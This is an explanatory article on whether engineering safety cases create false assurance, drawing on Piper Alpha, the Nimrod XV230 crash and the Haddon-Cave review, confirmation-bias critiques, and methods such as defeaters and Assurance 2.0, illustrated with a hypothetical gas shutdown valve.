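# Do safety cases give a false sense of assurance? Critiques of assurance arguments and the difficulty of reviewing them

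## What a safety case is and how one can mislead

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or customer reads it before deciding whether the system may operate. British nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railway signalling systems and military aircraft have safety cases, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have recently begun to write them as well. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties. Critics worry that a safety case can leave its readers more confident than they should be.

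Every safety case has a claim to establish, evidence (tests, analyses and records), and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, treats the explicit argument as the main novelty, since older standards mostly list the evidence to produce and leave readers to work out why it should be enough. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, says both are needed because argument without evidence is "unfounded" and evidence without argument is "unexplained". The argument is almost never a proof, and Rushby calls it inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim likely without guaranteeing it.

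A safety case also includes context and assumptions. The context specifies which version of the system the claim covers, where that system runs, and what counts as a failure. Assumptions are statements the author relies on but does not support. Kelly also distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and supporting material, from the safety case report, which summarizes it, so someone who has read only the report has not checked the case.

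### From rules to goals

A regulator can tell a company what to build, or it can set a goal and ask the company to argue that it has met it. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires only that people be kept from falling over, so the owner may use a rail, a wall or some new method. The owner then has to show in a safety case that the chosen method works.

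Penny and colleagues criticised prescriptive safety rules. Two of them worked for Britain's civil aviation regulator and were helping to write a goal-based rule for air traffic software. They argued that a company that has fitted the required rail has done its legal duty, so if somebody falls anyway, whoever wrote the rule is to blame. They also argued that prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they suit new technology badly and can end up forbidding newer good practice.

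Goal-based standards have drawbacks too. Inspectors have to judge an argument, which is harder than checking a rail with a tape measure. Penny and colleagues reported that some defence contractors, after several years under these standards, still found it hard to write reasonable arguments or produce convincing evidence. Safety staff often arrived after the design was finished and had to justify it as it stood. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical basis for preferring one kind of regulation to the other and reached no definitive conclusion.

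The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. According to Rushby, it began writing them for plant designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type with a computer-based shutdown system. The engineers realised that they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. These arguments took years to become readable. In 1995, three researchers quoted by Rushby still had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument.

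In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals. This approach spread offshore because of the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, on 6 July 1988. An explosion in the gas compression module set off a series of larger fires, and 167 men died. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the findings to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But the inspection system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, and the company's senior managers were "too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained".

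The main one of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that each operator should assess its own installation and submit a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, and the provision of a temporary refuge and means of escape. No new installation was to start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Previously, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced one rigid set of rules on every installation. Cullen expected goals to replace most rules, but some detailed rules to remain. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces them.

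The safety case was introduced in the North Sea to correct managers' unearned confidence, but critics say it produces the same kind of confidence.

### A shutdown valve

One member of parliament told the Commons that pipelines kept discharging gas onto the Piper Alpha platform during the fire. Before Cullen reported, the government brought in new regulations on emergency shutdown valves, which close on a signal to cut off the gas in a pipeline.

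Suppose the operator of a hypothetical valve of this kind claims that the valve fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. A demand is one call to close, and the fraction of demands on which the valve fails is its probability of failure on demand. The context defines "fails" as "is not fully shut within 30 seconds", with the pipeline at its normal pressure. The author argues for the claim by going through the ways the valve could fail: the design is inadequate, a part breaks, or the valve slowly seizes up between checks.

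| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The design can shut off the gas at full pipeline pressure within 30 seconds | Calculations of the closing spring's force; factory tests at full pressure |
| Parts break rarely enough to meet the target | 2,000 closures of identical valves on a test rig, with no failures |
| Maintenance staff find and repair a sticking valve before an emergency | A written test procedure; five years of maintenance records |

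Many authors would draw this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. The top claim would go at the top of the page, with a parallelogram beneath it for the strategy ("argue over each way the valve can fail") and the three sub-claims below that. Each sub-claim has circles below it, called solutions, which contain only a reference to the evidence, such as the number of a test report. Context goes in a box with rounded ends, and assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context and assumptions.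 The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

A tidy diagram of this sort is not an engineering result, although it looks like one. SCSC says that using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument". A solid arrow means only that the author thinks the support is sufficient. Rushby also objects that GSN lets an author leave out the strategy, or the justification for it, when these seem obvious, and different readers may then fill in different ones. Without the strategy parallelogram in the valve diagram, one engineer may read the three sub-claims as a complete list of the ways to fail, while another reads them only as three facts that support the main claim.

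The valve case has a worse gap. The test rig used clean, dry gas, but gas in a real pipeline can carry sand and water, which make valves stick. The step from "no failures in 2,000 closures" to "parts break rarely enough" therefore assumes that the pipeline gas is as clean as the rig gas, and nobody wrote that assumption down. All the evidence in the table could be genuine and the top claim could still be false. Rushby argues that there is little logical difference between an assumption and any other sub-claim, because the conclusion needs both to be true. On that view, the valve case has a fourth sub-claim with no evidence under it. Leaving this sub-claim out of the diagram makes it much harder to challenge, whereas any platform engineer could have objected to an oval saying "pipeline gas is clean".

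### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that exceeds what the argument and evidence justify. In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) similarly define it as "unjustified confidence that safety goals have been met", and trace it to safety work that raises confidence while revealing little about real problems.

One of their examples has the same shape as the valve. In November 2006 the maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries drove a steel nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit. From this one documented test it concluded that a short in a single cell would neither spread to other cells nor start a fire. The conclusion influenced both the battery's enclosure and the calculation of its risk. Boeing reviewed the analysis, representatives of the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's, and neither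 caught the mistake. In January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours, batteries on two aircraft failed, with overheating spreading from cell to cell. (This was a conventional safety assessment, with no GSN diagram in sight. The weakness long predates the notation.)

A safety case can give false assurance in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The author may argue towards a fixed conclusion. Somebody whose job is to show that the valve meets its target will cite the 2,000 clean closures and may never look for sand. Critics made this charge most forcefully over the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case missed the hazard that destroyed it in 2006. Official definitions may encourage the habit. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) compares several of them. Britain's military aviation regulator asks for a compelling case that an aircraft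 is safe, whereas its nuclear regulator asks for a description of the risks and the measures against them. The guidance adds that a well-made case that fails to establish its top claim has still succeeded, because people then know that the system is not yet demonstrably safe.

A safety case can also mislead when its author makes an honest mistake and the reviewer misses it. A reviewer of the valve case could confirm that every sub-claim has evidence, that the reports exist and that the signatures are in order, without asking what gas was in the rig. Rushby's largest concern about safety cases is that reviewers will miss such mistakes. Engineers across an industry scrutinize its shared guidelines, but a case written for one system may have no readers outside the developer except the regulator.

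Sometimes the evidence cannot establish the claim, however careful everyone is. Two thousand closures without a failure do not show that the valve meets its target, because a valve that failed once in 5,000 demands, twice as often as the claim allows, would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing every test. Penny and colleagues say that evidence can "run out of steam" in this way, and they put the limit for convincing reliability testing at roughly 100,000 hours between failures.

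The last way is to overstate confidence in the argument itself. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes the valve, and it holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The chance that the reasoning is unsound, called argument doubt, is a separate quantity that the valve diagram doesn't show. A reviewer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw should not accept the 1 in 10,000 figure, because if the flaw is real, the valve might fail far more often.

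A safety case can be badly wrong without an accident ever happening. Suppose that sand makes the real valve fail once in every 500 demands, at least twenty times as often as its operator claims, and that the valve is needed twice a year for 25 years. The chance that it works on all 50 demands is about 90 per cent, so the platform would most likely retire without the valve ever having failed. Rae and Alexander make the general point that organisations often get several chances to catch a hazard, so one misleading piece of safety work need not end in catastrophe.

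A failure does not show that a safety case was bad, either. Suppose 200 valves are better than claimed, each failing on average once in 20,000 demands. Over the same 25 years they would face 10,000 demands between them, and the chance that at least one fails is roughly two in five. Such a failure is a good reason to reread the safety case, but the author never claimed that failure was impossible. Hindsight makes the rereading harder. Rae and Alexander warn that beliefs which look unreasonable to an investigator were probably rational to people who did not know what was coming, so judging the case fairly depends on what its author and reviewers could have known when they signed it.

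## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the fatal hazard

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) flew from 1969. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, finished about 18 months earlier. The team that wrote it listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 but never assessed it properly, and the Ministry of Defence then rated the hazard tolerable.

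The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after about two years of work. He had no statutory powers, his team sat in ministry premises, and the ministry lent him some of the staff. But Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that his conclusions and his willingness to name people left no doubt about his independence. (Hugh Pennington had himself chaired a public inquiry, into a food-poisoning outbreak.)

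### A hot pipe beside the fuel

The fire began near the root of the right wing, in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay, which was close to fuel pipes. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, had run a cross-feed duct through the bottom of the bay. According to SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, this duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct could reach about 400 degrees Celsius. In about 1979 British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley's aircraft business, connected an extra air-conditioning pack to the duct. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, which gave fuel a new way into the bay because a tank could overflow while being filled.

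The warnings included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, which people got used to. In 1998 an RAF review team reported that the fleet was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment", according to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry's organisation. In November 2004, with the safety case almost finished, the air-conditioning duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

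XV230 had just taken on fuel from a tanker when its crew received fire and smoke warnings. According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew carried out emergency drills, sent a mayday call and turned for Kandahar, but they could not reach the burning part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

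Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so there is some doubt about where the fuel came from. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, said in response to the Review that the cause "will never finally be determined". Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, or failing that from a leaking coupling, and he considered damage from a failed duct much less likely. His criticism of the safety case applies whichever source is right, because all three would have brought fuel into contact with the same duct in the same bay, and the safety case had an entry for a fire there.

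### How the safety case went wrong

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Review that Pennington quotes. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, while this work was under way. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, so it was looking for flaws in its own predecessors' designs. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which supported the fleet in service, managed the work and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave describes their roles in the Review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

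Most of the people involved in the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the work by turning it into a form-filling exercise.

Thirty years of flying is evidence, but weaker evidence than it sounds. The refuelling equipment did not become permanent until about 1989, so the fleet had flown with all three design flaws for only about 12 years when the work began. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s, while the airframes got older. Much of the record therefore came from younger aircraft in a different configuration. The tests of the hypothetical shutdown valve had a similar weakness, because they used cleaner gas than the pipeline carried.

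BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73, the entry for a fire involving the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

Leaving a hazard open is acceptable as long as the customer knows. But according to Haddon-Cave's summary, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open.

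The project team and QinetiQ could have checked by reading BAE's reports. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. It also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ never clarified its own role, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

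The project team then had to categorise the risk of each outstanding hazard, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. He also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". Seeing that flaw did not take sophisticated analysis, and an engineer who worked on the bay might well have pointed it out. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

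Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that one written with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

Haddon-Cave also blamed pressures within the ministry, not only the safety case and the people who wrote it. The ministry's logistics organisation reorganised itself repeatedly while trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. Full airworthiness audits lapsed. The project team's leader said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the leader's failures, but he did not excuse them. The pressures also make it harder to tell how much of the trouble came from the safety case as a method, because the same distracted team might have done any other kind of safety review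 just as badly.

### Twelve shortcomings

Haddon-Cave's terms of reference also covered how the ministry compiled safety cases in general. He attributed twelve shortcomings to "a significant proportion" of its safety cases, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had heard complaints similar to many of these about railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. The table groups the twelve shortcomings by cause and shows which of them Haddon-Cave traced back to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

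| Cause | Shortcomings of military safety cases | Complaints at Ladbroke Grove |
|---|---|---|
| The authors do not know the system first-hand | Routine outsourcing to consultants; little input from operators and maintainers | Both |
| The authors write to satisfy a rule or a customer | Written only for compliance; argues that the system is safe without asking why it might not be | Written for compliance |
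| Bulk hides what matters | Excessive length; obscure language; equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards; cost out of proportion to the risk | Unnecessary detail; documents that staff found hard to understand |
| The system is old | Digging up decades-old design paperwork; ignoring deterioration with age | None |
| Nobody tests or uses the finished document | Audits of the process and not the substance; documents left on a shelf | Both |

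Some of these problems encourage others. Haddon-Cave wrote that consultants often made their reports long to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". Some consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Their safety cases were so formulaic that secretaries had prepared some of them.

Mr Brown, an assistant chief inspector of railways, told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Major Holden, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen's inquiry reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began.

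The same complaints came from two industries, so the faults were probably not unique to the Nimrod team. However, both inquiries followed fatal accidents, and such inquiries are bound to collect complaints. Neither could determine how many companies had written good safety cases and had no accidents.

### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave called what he had found "paper safety", a culture in which people produce documents about safety to the detriment of actual safety. He told a nuclear industry conference in 2017 that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" and had lulled people into a false sense of security. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation. He had seen diagrams yards long and warned that "there is a false comfort in complexity".

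In the same speech, Haddon-Cave recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York on the traps that safety case authors fall into. One trap is to draw a box stating that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and cite the hazard log as support, when the log shows a less straightforward picture. With the Nimrod, a reader who checked the log would have found 40 per cent of the hazards still open, which such a statement alone would not have revealed.

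Even so, he called safety cases "invaluable" and said they were here to stay, because they give people a structure for analysing and reducing risks. He had advised the ministry to keep them, provided it wrote them in-house with front-line crews and renamed them "risk cases".

The ministry kept safety cases. It set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), on 1 April 2010, and the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists many of the organisational changes as complete by 2012. Under the regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, the person responsible for operating an aircraft in service owns its safety case, and someone free of undue pressure from commercial interests or rank must check it. The manual also calls for safety cases to deal explicitly with riskier activities, including air-to-air refuelling.

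Practice changed more slowly than the rules. The Military Aviation Authority reported in *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019) that the equipment team often still led the management of safety cases. It added that people had used the term so inconsistently that safety management might suffer.

### How much the Nimrod proves

The Nimrod safety case failed at the analysis, the handover, the independent check and the final risk rating. These were meant to be separate safeguards, with later stages catching earlier mistakes, but they failed together because most of the people at every stage believed the aircraft was safe. Another reviewer with the same belief would probably not have helped.

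It is less clear how much false confidence the document created. People already believed the aircraft was safe, and air crews who had never heard of the safety case cannot have been reassured by it. It mainly misled people in the project team and at QinetiQ, who thought that BAE had dealt with the hazards. The greater harm may have been a wasted opportunity, because the ministry spent four years on a systematic search for hazards that then appeared to be complete.

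One accident also cannot show how often safety cases fail, because investigators study the ones that preceded disasters. If a safety case had persuaded engineers on some other aircraft to move a hot duct away from the fuel, there would have been no crash and no inquiry. Haddon-Cave's "significant proportion" is an informed judgement, not a count, and other evidence is needed to establish how often safety cases succeed.

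The accident also does not show that the Nimrod would have been safer without a safety case. The cross-feed duct had been in place for more than 30 years when work on the safety case started, and ordinary inspections and engineering reviews had not removed the danger. Without a safety case under way, somebody might have taken the burst duct on XV227 more seriously, or the ministry might have saved £400,000 and left the aircraft unchanged.

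Haddon-Cave instead compared the safety case that BAE and the ministry produced with a careful one. He argues convincingly that a careful author would have found the hazard. At least one remedy was also available, because the ministry stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air after the accident. The defence secretary cited this step when the Review came out, according to Wired-Gov. It is harder to know whether the ministry would have stopped refuelling in the air in 2005 because of a document, without a crash. It was short of money and busy with two wars, and it had dismissed the 1998 warning.

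## Why authors of safety cases tend to confirm that the system is safe

Most of the people who worked on the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the task itself encourages this assumption, although the Nimrod team's distraction and familiarity with an old aircraft could also explain it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She believes that somebody who has to write such an argument will look for reasons to accept it.

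This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. SCSC points out that cognitive biases are unintentional, and that deliberately overlooking bad news is a different human trait. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many Nimrod hazards it had left open, so that omission was not confirmation bias, and measures to reduce bias would not have helped.

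### Leveson's argument

In her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says that people concentrate on evidence that confirms the goal they have set themselves. If the goal is to prove that a system is safe, they will collect evidence of safety and build an argument from it. In her view, they can always find enough evidence to argue that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous.

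In the hypothetical shutdown valve example, the author cited 2,000 closures in clean gas without a failure, but a valve that jams in sandy gas would have passed those tests too. The author could run another 2,000 closures in clean gas, add the spring calculations and attach five more years of maintenance records without learning how the valve behaves in sandy gas. Only a test that a bad valve would probably fail can distinguish it from a good one, and an author trying to support the claim has no particular reason to run that test.

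Leveson also complains that safety work starts too late. Once engineers have finished a design, fixing a newly discovered hazard means rework and delay, while rewording the argument takes a few days. She thinks engineers should analyse hazards as they make design decisions, so that preparing the case for the regulator only means packaging work already done. In December 2013 she told a mailing list of safety engineers that "Engineering is not about making 'arguments.'" In July 2020, in *Nancy’s White Papers*, she was still objecting to the effort people put into assuring systems after completing the design. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls the result a "Paperwork Culture" and gives Haddon-Cave's "paper safety" as an example.

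Leveson's solution, as quoted by SCSC, is that certification should consist of attempts to show that the system is unsafe. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a model of who or what controls each part of a system. The analysts decide what the system must never do, then look for scenarios in which it would do it, including some in which every component works as intended. Leveson's team used STPA on an American missile defence system, in what she calls a "non-advocate" assessment. They found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

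That is a strong result, although Leveson is reporting on her own method. It also doesn't show that safety cases have to be worse, because an author could run STPA and include the findings in one.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objects to the term "confirmation bias". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) reserves it for a loop in which people act as if a belief were true, nothing goes wrong, and they believe it more strongly. His example is a vicar who regularly races downhill towards a main street on a bicycle with poor brakes and has never yet met a car. (Thirty years of safe Nimrod flights strengthened the ministry's belief that the aircraft was safe in much the same way.) Ladkin thinks Leveson is really worried about readers who, faced with hundreds of pages, half of which they cannot follow, accept "acceptably safe" almost on faith.

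SCSC uses the term more broadly, and the choice of word doesn't matter much. But authors searching selectively is a separate problem from readers giving up on a long document, because a more sceptical author may well write an even longer one.

### How the bias appears in practice

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation used for an argument influences its structure. This matters because authors have nowhere to record their doubts in a notation with symbols only for support. However, an experiment on structure cannot show how many hazards biased authors miss, and it is hard to say how often the bias spoils a real safety case.

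Even supporters of safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) of the University of York, where GSN originated, call the risk of it a credible criticism. Rushby says that allowing for fallible human judgement when assessing a case mainly means finding ways to counter this bias.

SCSC describes how people scrutinise evidence that contradicts their beliefs but readily accept evidence that supports them. For example, an engineer may check the timer for faults after one slow closure in a set of valve tests, but not after a fast one. SCSC also describes how authors who have spent years on a safety case may reject new information that threatens it, such as a rising number of failures in service.

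Tim Kelly, also of York and one of the main developers of GSN, described seven traps in a 2008 article called "Are Safety Cases Working?" The one closest to Leveson's complaint is the "apologetic" safety case. Its author knows that something does not work as intended, but redesign would be too expensive, so the author explains why the problem is acceptable. Authors can also gloss over unresolved details, include routine detail without turning it into an argument, or treat the document as the goal. Large, colourful diagrams can make everyone overconfident, and people may never open the finished case again. Organisations that have somebody who can write a safety case often lack anyone with the skill to challenge it. Kelly drew on his expert observations and did not count how often these traps occur, but he had spent years promoting safety cases and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their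 faults.

### Commercial pressure

According to the podcast The Safety of Work, a company under a safety case regime has to convince a client, an independent assessor or a regulator that its system is safe. By then the company has usually spent a lot of money on the system, and it may earn nothing back until they agree.

A false alarm also costs the company money much sooner than a missed problem does. If whoever writes the valve's safety case raises a false alarm about sand, the operator pays for the delay this year. If the author misses a real problem, probably nothing happens, because the platform so rarely needs the valve. An author could miss real problems on several platforms and still have an excellent record.

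Outside consultants may feel the pressure too, since they depend on clients for their next contract. Andrew Rae (2013) wrote in *Measurement + Control* that companies running major hazard sites seemed to outsource their safety reports widely, though his only evidence was anecdotes and advertisements.

Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil and gas for the Health and Safety Executive from 1991 to 2001, rejects any suggestion that industry wanted safety cases because they were convenient. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, his review of Leveson's paper of the same title, he says that complying with the new rules was neither cheap nor easy, and that safety cases came from Lord Cullen's careful inquiry into Piper Alpha, not from a political decision. He is probably right about the North Sea, but he is explaining why Britain adopted safety cases. Even a company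 that never asked for the rules wants approval for its own platform.

### Regulators and an early start

Wilkinson disputes Leveson's claim about offshore accident rates but accepts what she says about confirmation bias. He replies that British and Australian regulators emphasise rigorous challenge for this reason, and that she pays too little attention to those regulators. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the author is an advocate, as long as someone competent challenges the safety case. Wilkinson is well informed but hardly neutral, since he helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety authority.

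Rae's experience gives Wilkinson some support. In another thread on the mailing list, *Safety Cases*, Rae asked how often colleagues had seen an analysis of a nearly finished design lead to a correction. He had read many numerical risk analyses of such designs, and the only corrections he had seen came from reviewing the analysis, never from carrying it out. This is one engineer's recollection, but it suggests that reviewers do catch problems and that authors who start late rarely find a reason to change anything, as Leveson would expect.

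A regulator needs time and knowledge to challenge a safety case. Kelly notes in the lecture slides *Safety Cases* (2011) that developers know more about their products than regulators do. Rae gives the example of Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005. Its safety report had been submitted well over a year earlier, but nobody had finished reviewing it.

Habli and colleagues at York respond that any critic who thinks people only ever produce safety cases at the end of development is starting from a false premise. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two pioneers of the method, wrote in 2000 that the safety case should be an integral part of development and continue throughout the system's life. Starting early does help, because a different seal costs very little if the author asks about sand while engineers are still choosing a valve.

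Leveson could answer that people should write safety cases this way but don't. Rae, who was then at York himself, wished she had fewer examples of safety cases written in retrospect to support her position. He admitted that the reply "But that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes less convincing every time it happens. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, agrees that some practitioners still leave the safety case until the end. Starting early also doesn't change the author's goal, so a biased author has more time to collect support.

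Rae's better defence is that every demonstration of safety is open to confirmation bias, including a demonstration that a company has followed all the rules. A company that relies on rules may never have to explain why its tests are good enough, whereas a safety case author has to write the reasons down, and other people can criticise them. This is an advantage only for reasons that are written down, and nobody wrote down that the valve case depended on clean gas.

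### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted authors to replace the safety case with a risk case, which sets out how a system could be dangerous and how its operator manages each risk. Finding a new hazard is progress for someone writing a risk case, whereas it creates a problem for someone writing a safety case. A risk case for the valve would start by listing the ways that gas could keep flowing after the signal to close, and someone making that list is more likely to consider what the pipe contains.

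The Ministry of Defence kept the term "safety case", possibly because contractors and other regulators already used it. It also kept the old goal of a compelling case for safety. SCSC mentions that a new definition, though easy to write, may oblige an organisation to revisit all its existing cases.

A risk case might not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because the team had already listed the fatal hazard, as H73, and rated it tolerable. An author can fill in a list of risks as mechanically as an argument for safety, and a reviewer can sign the list without reading it.

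SCSC would like a single document that argues both that a system is safe and that it is unsafe. Alternatively, somebody could write a separate "unsafe case", much as a court hears a prosecution and a defence. SCSC does not want authors to look only for faults, because that could bias them the other way. It also recommends some easy habits, such as asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?", because "Am I right?" tends to draw answers only from people who agree.

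### Recording doubts in the argument

Eliminative argumentation makes objections part of the safety case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The author lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong, and tries to eliminate each one. Confidence grows as the author eliminates defeaters, regardless of how much supporting evidence there is. If a valve's safety case lists four defeaters and the author has eliminated three, the confidence score is three out of four.

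Such a score can mislead. The author had a perfect score after listing three defeaters and eliminating them all. Adding sand to the list lowers the score, even though it makes the case more complete. A count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

Hawkins builds a similar search into ordinary GSN diagrams. Each time authors break a claim into sub-claims, they have to look for challenges before going further. He does not want to leave this to reviewers, because authors would then think only about the positive side. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Records from earlier pumps show that the materials can cause allergic reactions, so the author has to add a hazard to the log and deal with it. Hawkins advises authors to keep the challenge and the response in the finished document, so that readers can see what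 the author considered.

Assurance 2.0, a method devised by Bloomfield and Rushby, also requires authors to record defeaters and how they resolved them. The finished argument should be "indefeasible", which Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, defines as having considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the authors' assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask authors to judge how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one, and recommend writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite claim.

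### A defeater for the valve

The defeater for the valve case is that the pipeline gas carries sand and the test gas did not. Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge, because it casts doubt on the link between the evidence and the claim. The valve may still meet its target of failing on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the 2,000 clean closures are no longer a good reason to think so. A record of an identical valve jamming repeatedly in service would be a rebuttal, because it is evidence that the claim itself is false.

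The author could sample the pipeline gas, which might show that it is as clean as the test gas. That would answer the defeater, though somebody could still ask whether the samples came from steady flow or from a restart, when gas might stir up sand. The operator could fit a filter, but this changes the system and so requires a new argument about the filter. The operator could also time every routine closure and investigate the slow ones. This would not settle the doubt now, but it might give a warning before the valve jams.

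The most direct response is to repeat the tests with sand in the gas. Suppose the worry is that sand makes the valve fail once in every 500 demands. The table compares that valve with one that fails once in 10,000 demands in any gas, assuming that the two perform equally well in clean gas and that each closure is independent of the others.

| Test completed without a failure | Chance for the good valve | Chance for the valve that jams in sand | Ratio |
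|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 closures in clean gas | 82% | 82% | 1 |
| 500 closures in sandy gas | 95% | 37% | 2.6 |
| 1,500 closures in sandy gas | 86% | 5% | 17 |

The ratio measures how strongly the result favours the good valve. The original tests looked like the most impressive item in the file, but their ratio is 1, so they provide no evidence about sand. Five hundred sandy closures are weak evidence, and 1,500 are fairly strong. Even 1,500 only make a failure rate as bad as 1 in 500 unlikely, which is far from showing a rate of 1 in 10,000. Under Assurance 2.0, the author would record the remaining doubt, and somebody would have to decide openly whether to accept it.

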